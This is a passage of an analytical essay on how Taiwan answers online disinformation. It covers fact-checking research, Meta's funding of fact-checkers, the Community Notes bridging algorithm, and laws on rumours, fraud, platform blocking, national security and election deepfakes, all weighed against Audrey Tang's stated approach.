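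*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 newer studies of fact-checking on social media for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. It rates the impact of both professional and community fact-checking as moderate and finds that the effects are often short-lived. Professionals tend to earn more trust, while communities work faster and cover more posts. The review favours hybrid systems in which volunteers find and annotate claims and professionals review the most important ones. Thirteen of the 21 studies examined Community Notes or its predecessor, and more than half came from North America or focused on the United States, so the review provides little evidence about closed chats on LINE.

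Their review also contradicts one of Tang's reasons for using humour. On SayIt, Tang says research shows that a blunt rebuttal, which Taiwanese people call "slapping the face", makes the person spreading a rumour believe it more. Brandtzaeg and colleagues find that this is rare. But they cite evidence that people resist corrections less when they confirm what is true than when they refute what is false, so a gentle tone may be sensible even though Tang's reason for it is mostly wrong.

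Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled posts. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), whose work Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled false headlines look more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. It matters most where fact-checkers cover few claims. The Taiwan FactCheck Center had only six full-time fact-checking reporters in January 2025 and published just over 540 fact-checks that year, about one and a half a day. Schee called fact-checking "futile" for this reason, comparing Cofacts' daily output to a needle in an ocean. Politicians' posts are a particular risk because Meta's exemption leaves even their false claims unlabelled.

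A correction can have political effects too. In *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, Bauer and Wilson showed people in Taiwan a real rumour and its rebuttal to test whether such material divides Taiwanese parties or unites people against China. They found at best mixed evidence of polarisation, but consistent evidence of a backlash against China, although neither text mentioned China. Their experiment is the most direct evidence from Taiwan, and it gives some reason to doubt that each rumour splits the public further, but it does not support Tang's claim about sharing.

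Official rebuttals have also supplied material for new rumours. After Typhoon Danas broke tens of thousands of solar panels in July 2025, the environment ministry soaked debris in strong acid for months and found that it released negligible amounts of heavy metal. According to Hung, people then compared the acid-test figures with drinking-water limits and claimed that panels in reservoirs could poison the supply with lead.

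There is less evidence about Taiwan as a whole. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2021) judged that disinformation had lost influence there, but added, "To what degree, it is hard to say." It cited the successful 2020 election as a sign that government and civil society had been effective together. Several measures were in force by then, so the election doesn't show how much notices contributed. Notices also don't address manipulation that contains no false claims, and Tang said in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that disinformation might no longer make up most foreign manipulation.

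### Independence and Meta's money

The Taiwan FactCheck Center refuses government money, but people still accuse it of censoring Facebook posts, choosing topics unfairly and hiding its finances. Early in 2025, a rumour spread that the US government's aid agency was funding it through the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros created. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the centre's chairman, Lo Shih-hung, publicly denied this. Lo said the foundations had given NT$14.487 million (about US$441,000) between 2021 and mid-2024, that the money was Soros's own, and that the donations had not continued, though the centre had hoped they would.

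Fact-checkers who refuse government money can still depend on the ministries for information. On SayIt, Tang gives the example of who prints the ballots. The fact-checkers then have to verify what the government tells them about itself. In the law thesis on fact-checkers and the state, Liu lists funding, control over staff, and neutrality in choosing and judging claims among the main points of dispute.

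Refusing state money has also left the centre dependent on technology companies. It joined Meta's paid fact-checking programme in 2019, and MyGoPen joined in 2020. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and called fact-checkers "too politically biased". Meta's contracts in Taiwan continued. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【2024年事實查核形勢報告】科技公司紛畫界線 加深查核組織營運不確定性* (2025) confirmed in April that the centre was still a partner.

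Reports from December 2025 disagree about whether Meta had already cut the centre's funding. The Taipei Times (2025), citing Nikkei Asia, wrote that Meta supplied nearly half of the centre's revenue and Google more than 30 percent. It described Meta's funding as "severed", although the centre warned that the contract could end in January 2026. Taiwan News, also citing Nikkei Asia, called the money "in doubt", which fits that warning better. In March 2026, the Oversight Board cited media reports that Meta had renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less funding. Taiwanese fact-checkers have therefore probably lost part of Meta's money, but these reports do not show how much, or that Meta ended the partnership.

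Professional fact-checkers' position remains insecure. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reported in September that Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 countries, aiming to replace professional fact-checkers there. Meta gave no date for the switch and kept its existing programme running during the test. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 76 percent of the organisations surveyed called their finances vulnerable or in crisis.

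Zuckerberg's remarks also hurt fact-checkers whose contracts survived. In *Foresee a post-Meta era for fact-checkers in Asia*, Bui reports that the head of a Mongolian fact-checking group said at a discussion in Taipei in May 2025 that the group had lost many followers as soon as Zuckerberg spoke. Local critics had quickly repeated the accusation of censorship.

In the January 2025 column, Tang attributed Meta's move away from fact-checking to users' complaints and, "even more significant", to pressure from Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the US communications regulator. Carr had questioned whether platforms that outsource moderation and keep it opaque still act in good faith, which he treated as a condition of their legal immunity. On this account, governments can interfere with public debate by discouraging corrections as well as by ordering removals.

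### Community Notes and bridging

Tang nevertheless welcomed the replacement. Community Notes publishes a volunteer's note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method called bridging-based ranking. Meta does not demote posts that receive notes, which removes the main free-speech objection to its earlier labels.

Andreou and Sirivianos explain the calculation. The software predicts how a rater will judge a note with this formula:

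predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generously the rater tends to rate, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a line of disagreement, which the software works out from past ratings alone. Whether a note is published depends mainly on i_n.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.5, i_u is 0, and two camps have viewpoint scores of +1 and −1. If only the first camp likes a note, a viewpoint score of +0.5 for the note accounts for every rating (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so i_n stays at 0. If both camps like it, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, and i_n rises to 0.5. The real model pulls these values towards zero to avoid overfitting, but it separates partisan support from shared support in the same way.

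Tang argues in the column that this makes manipulation largely harmless, because manipulators would have to write notes that both sides endorse, and in doing so would be "effectively promoting intergroup understanding".

This overlooks people who want to keep a note from appearing. They can do that without writing anything both sides like, because they only have to stop one side's approval from building up. In a 2025 simulation that Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, Truong and colleagues found that small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared, and that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful ones. The software infers viewpoints from ratings, so coordinated accounts could in principle also rate old notes to look like opponents and then agree on a new one.

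A simulation does not prove that anyone has done this. Meta tries to prevent it by requiring a verified phone number or two-factor authentication and by admitting contributors gradually and at random. The Oversight Board nevertheless advises Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, which could well include Taiwan. According to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), officials flagged nearly 2,700 suspect accounts before the November 2026 local elections.

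Who counts as "both sides" also depends on which division the software measures. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from X and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that caused the least disagreement on this second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the current model can miss it when a note wins over both people who trust institutions and people who distrust them.

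The Taiwan FactCheck Center also objects that agreement is not the same as accuracy. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. Users never saw those notes in 74 percent of cases. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (2026) found notes on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checking programme did.

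Two studies describe volunteers' reliance on professional fact-checkers differently, though the difference is partly one of wording. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined 664,000 English notes on X. They found that at least 5 percent linked to professional fact-checkers, including 7 percent of notes rated helpful and 1 percent of those rated unhelpful, and concluded that successful notes rely heavily on professionals. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, studied notes in 79 languages and called the overall reliance minimal, though they too found that people rate notes citing fact-checkers as more helpful. Most notes don't cite a professional report, but Borenstein and colleagues found such citations especially common in notes about health, science and wider conspiracy theories, so losing professional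 fact-checkers would do the most harm on those subjects.

The column extends Tang's older idea in one respect, since the post stays up and other people's context appears beneath it. It also changes who has the authority to issue a notice. In 2019, Tang's model relied on accredited fact-checkers who examined evidence and published a verdict, whereas Community Notes relies on agreement between opposing camps. Tang does not propose that Taiwan drop its professional fact-checkers, but gives them no part in the new system. Tang also writes that running a platform "should not be a matter of counting heads", a standard Cofacts does not meet because readers' votes decide which answer comes first, regardless of the voters' camps.

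## What Taiwan still removes, restricts or punishes

Taiwanese courts fine people for spreading rumours, platforms risk fines if they leave up fraudulent advertisements, and the government has blocked an entire Chinese app. Tang openly supports some of these limits. Tang has also said that the Taiwanese administration answers disinformation without taking anything down. That is true of the process in which LINE users flag messages and fact-checkers report on them, where no official can delete a message, but not of Taiwanese law as a whole.

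### Rules about money

Tang accepts strict rules for election advertising. Advertisers must disclose who funded them, and nobody abroad may pay. Officials can enforce these rules by tracing payments, without judging whether an advertisement is true, which fits Tang's wish to keep ministers from ruling on claims.

Whether the Anti-Infiltration Act applies also depends on who is behind an activity. It passed before the 2020 national elections, while Tang was a minister. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, people who receive support from "hostile external forces" to disrupt elections face up to five years in prison under the Act. The Kuomintang (KMT), which was and still is in opposition to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) government, warns that politicians could misuse it.

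### The rumour clause

Under the Social Order Maintenance Act of 1991, anyone who spreads a rumour "sufficient to affect public peace" faces up to three days' detention or a fine of up to NT$30,000 (about US$950). In *假訊息與臺灣司法之回應* (2022), a study of how Taiwan's courts respond to disinformation, law professor Lin Chun-yuan traces the clause to a police law from the martial-law period that defined the offence identically. One claimant later told a court that Taipei police had imposed five days' detention under the old law for "rumours" that the country was neither free nor democratic.

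The main difference today is that police can only refer a case, and a judge decides. Lin Chun-yuan found 438 rulings under the clause between 2007 and July 2020:

| Period | Rulings | Punished | Not punished | Dismissed | Share punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2017 | 52 | 11 | 36 | 5 | 21% |
| 2018 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 53% |
| 2019 | 152 | 35 | 117 | 0 | 23% |
| January–July 2020 | 215 | 52 | 163 | 0 | 24% |
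| **Total** | **438** | **108** | **325** | **5** | **25%** |

The jump in 2019 followed the governing party's decision, after the local elections of late 2018, to press police to use the clause against false information. The pandemic then brought more cases. Judges rejected most of the referrals, but people who were acquitted had still gone through a police interview and a court case, which may make them hesitate to post again. The figures also leave out anyone whom police questioned but did not refer. In January 2020, opposition politicians published a police plan that they said rewarded officers for referrals even when the court imposed no penalty. The National Police Agency replied that a local force had written it.

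Taiwan can also punish people for what they write in private chats. Lin Chun-yuan counted 91 rulings about messages on LINE, 20 of which ended in punishment, and 146 about Facebook, 39 of which did.

The clause is also much broader than Tang's definition of disinformation, which requires both intent and harm. It covers people who repeat a falsehood carelessly, although they can only be fined, and it does not require that any harm occurred. In the first case that ended in a penalty, in 2012, a woman invented a story about nearly being kidnapped at Taichung railway station, and her boyfriend shared it without knowing it was false. The court fined each of them NT$1,000. Tang's approach would be to inform the boyfriend that the story was false.

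Some judges have narrowed the clause. In 2007, a court in Taoyuan declined to punish a security manager who had said, when a housing complex's tap water foamed, that someone had poisoned it. The court held that the clause applies only if speakers know their claim is false, intend to spread it to the public and say something that would frighten listeners. Lin Chun-yuan finds that courts since 2018 have disagreed about whether people have a duty to check claims before sharing them, and whether damage to democratic politics counts as disturbing the peace.

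Judges are less lenient under the election law's article on false statements. In the same study, 56 of 88 such cases ended in punishment.

### A warning label ordered by officials

The hardest case for Tang's idea is the Digital Intermediary Services Act, a bill that Taiwan's media regulator, the National Communications Commission, proposed in June 2022 but that never reached the legislature. It was modelled on the European Union's Digital Services Act. The lawyers Lin and Yang explain in *The Shared Challenge of Regulating Online Platforms* that the bill would have let a government agency ask a court to order a platform to remove or restrict illegal content. While the court considered the request, the agency could have made the platform mark the material as possibly untrue.

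That interim label looks like public notice, but it would have come from the agency requesting removal rather than an independent fact-checker, and before any court had ruled. Ministries already contradict rumours on their own channels, and the draft would also have let officials attach their doubts to other people's posts.

There is a case for such a power. Lin and Yang opposed the draft, but they agree that false reports about the location of COVID-19 outbreaks made the disease harder to control, and that platforms have little reason to police harmful speech that earns them money. A label can be added before a court could rule, and removed if it is mistaken. But by then, most of the post's readers may have already seen it with the government's warning.

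Lin and Yang cite a survey in which 57.1 percent opposed the draft's approach to illegal content and 27.7 percent supported it. Hioe reports that PTT, the volunteer-moderated bulletin board that had signed the self-regulation pact, and Bahamut, another large forum, also objected, saying they could not operate under the same duties as Facebook. The premier suspended the bill, and the commission's spokesperson told the Taipei Times that it was "back to square one".

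The bill was the commission's work, not Tang's. Tang's general opposition to censorship counts against the removal orders, but it does not settle whether an official label is acceptable on a post that stays up. The label is acceptable if the post only has to remain available, but not if the checker must also be independent. Tang's repeated insistence that government should not oversee disinformation points to the second, stricter standard.

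### Fraudulent advertisements

Tang defends removal in cases of fraud. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 imposes heavy fines on platforms that fail to take down demonstrably fake content meant to mislead, such as a video of a celebrity promoting a product they never endorsed. Tang, who left the digital ministry that year, told Melbourne Asia Review that since the law took effect "there are no deep fake ads anymore" on Taiwan's Facebook or YouTube.

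Removing paid impersonation is easier to justify than removing a mistaken opinion or a disputed news report. The celebrity can say whether the endorsement is real, so nobody has to settle a political argument. The platform sold the space and profits from the deception. After the advertisement is removed, the advertiser can still make the same sales pitch under their own name. This fits Tang's older comparison with spam, where the false sender reveals the fraud.

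Tang's description of the results is probably too generous. Legal scholars cited by Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, counted more than 22,000 reported fraud cases on Facebook in Taiwan in December 2025. Not all of them will have involved deepfakes or advertisements, so the number does not directly contradict Tang, but it shows that fraud on the platform was still common more than a year after the law passed.

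Critics worry more about what the removal powers will cover next. I-CONnect's *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* argues that after the 2022 draft failed, the government stopped seeking one comprehensive platform law and instead added powers to laws on particular subjects, including fraud. In June 2026, the Central News Agency reported that a DPP legislator had announced a bill to extend this approach by making platforms remove content that the authorities identify as selling drugs. Selling drugs is a crime, like fraud, so this extension alone does not threaten political speech, but it makes agency decisions about what platforms must delete more normal.

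### Blocking Xiaohongshu

In December 2025, the government used the fraud law to order internet providers to block an entire social network for one year. The network, Xiaohongshu, is a Chinese app similar to Instagram and known in English as RedNote. Police had put the number of its Taiwanese users at more than three million. On 30 November 2026, days before the order was due to expire, the interior ministry extended it indefinitely.

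New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026) reports that the ministry justified the block by saying the app's owner had ignored official notices, refused to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and failed all 15 indicators in a security inspection. The ministry also said that reports of fraud involving the app fell by 77.2 percent from the 11 months before the block to the 11 months after, and that losses fell from more than NT$125 million to just over NT$35 million.

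Fraud on an app will fall when most people can no longer open it. The figures do not show whether the swindlers moved elsewhere, so the ministry cannot use them to say that the block reduced fraud overall. The company's refusal to deal with Taiwanese authorities is a stronger argument for the block, because fines and removal orders have little effect on a business with no local representative.

The block also cuts off millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, points out that Taiwan's constitution protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. The broadcaster SETN reported criticism that officials had not published clear conditions for lifting the block and that other platforms also had many fraud cases.

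Tang does not endorse banning social media, according to a Melbourne Asia Review article whose author visited Taiwan four months before the block. Tang prefers rules like those in the US state of Utah that let users take their data and contacts to another platform. Tang had left the cabinet by the time of the block.

### The national security proposals

On 18 December 2025, the Cabinet approved draft changes to the National Security Act that would extend removal to content much closer to political argument. The draft sets fines of NT$100,000 to NT$1 million for publicly advocating war against Taiwan or the end of its sovereignty by other non-peaceful means. According to the broadcaster TVBS, internet providers would have to restrict or remove content that promotes war.

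Reports differ on what would happen to false information. Domino Theory writes that platforms would have to remove anything the government considers "false or misleading" and a danger to national security, social order, or fiscal or economic stability. Taiwan News describes a duty to preserve data about such content and hand it to the authorities. If Domino Theory is right, the duty to remove content is the clearest departure from Tang's approach in any of these measures. A claim that a public pension fund is about to run out of money could be a malicious rumour, an honest forecast or good reporting, and the government has an interest in which one it is.

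The draft also relies less on judges than the rumour clause does. The interior ministry would decide whether someone had advocated war, after consulting the justice ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. Another Cabinet draft, reported by Focus Taiwan, would let the interior ministry order platforms to restrict similar content or suspend the accounts that spread it.

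The government's case rests on the threat from China. TVBS reported that in January 2026, shortly after Chinese military exercises, deputy interior minister Ma Shih-yuan told legislators that the threats extended into cyberspace and resembled early signs of Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Taiwan's National Security Bureau later counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false online information from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48 percent more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Because the total includes disputed claims, it is a better measure of the scale of the activity than of the number of lies. Fact-checking one post does little against the kind of network the bureau described, in which state media planted stories that troll networks and public relations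 firms then amplified, according to Rappler's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026).

The government also cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Taiwan has adopted into its own law and which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. That requirement supports the fines for advocating an invasion better than it supports removing false statements about the economy.

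The KMT says the definitions are vague and would give officials too much power over online speech. Clarence Chou, a lawyer who has defended protesters, told Domino Theory that the main danger is self-censorship: "If the language is too vague, people just won't speak at all." Ma dismissed fears about free speech as "an unrealistic and impractical fantasy", the Taipei Times reported. The government had already acted against speech of this kind in March 2025, when the authorities issued deportation notices to three Chinese women married to Taiwanese citizens over videos that advocated or alluded to a Chinese military takeover.

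The proposals had not become law by early November 2026. On 30 April, a legislative committee shelved the clause on advocating war after opposition members objected, and sent it to cross-party talks, according to the Taipei Times. Each side blames the other for the delay. A watchdog group quoted by 自由時報 (Liberty Times) said in September that the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party had blocked national security bills 1,297 times in the committee that sets the legislature's agenda. At a hearing on 5 November, a Taiwan People's Party legislator replied that a DPP chair had ended the April session and never scheduled another, Newtalk reported.

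### The 2026 local elections

Taiwan has a law for removing election deepfakes. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Eddy Yen-Ting Lin, 2026) describes the procedure, which the legislature added in May 2023, when Tang was digital minister. A candidate who appears in a manipulated recording can ask the police to examine it. If the police confirm that it is fake, the candidate can demand its removal, and platforms must comply within two days or face a fine.

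Nobody had used the procedure by May 2026. It protects candidates only after the official election notice, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before the vote. Police also cannot always prove that a recording is fake. In 2023, a video appeared to show the vice premier entering a hotel room with a woman, and police could not establish whether it was genuine. Eddy Yen-Ting Lin wants a stronger law, but also objects that the current one leaves police to distinguish deception from satire.

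A dispute in July 2026 showed why that matters. Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former KMT official, released a video about contaminated cooking oil in which an AI imitation of President Lai Ching-te's voice introduced itself as a carcinogen. Wei said police came to the door within two days and asked whether the video would be taken down. The police said they had only been checking facts. The video stayed online, but the interior ministry suggested it might amount to forgery or defamation, and the KMT accused the government of attempted censorship.

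Police were busier with other election cases. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that they had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November, and that 145 of these, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, had gone to the judicial authorities for further investigation. The most common type smeared candidates and their associates. Officials also blamed foreign forces, but said that tools for hiding a user's location made the source hard to establish. Police can therefore pursue Taiwanese suspects more easily than the foreign operations that the government cites to justify tougher laws.

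The opposition also turns to the police. When a fake film poster showed Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating rival candidates, his campaign responded by both publishing a clarification and filing a police report.

The suspected Chinese influence accounts that officials reported to Meta shortly before the vote on 28 November were on Threads, the company's text-based platform, according to Reuters. Meta then removed thousands of accounts that Taiwan had flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. Tang's statement about the administration is still literally true, because Meta removed the accounts. But Meta acted after the government gave notice, and on suspicion of a covert campaign rather than because a fact-checker had found the posts false.
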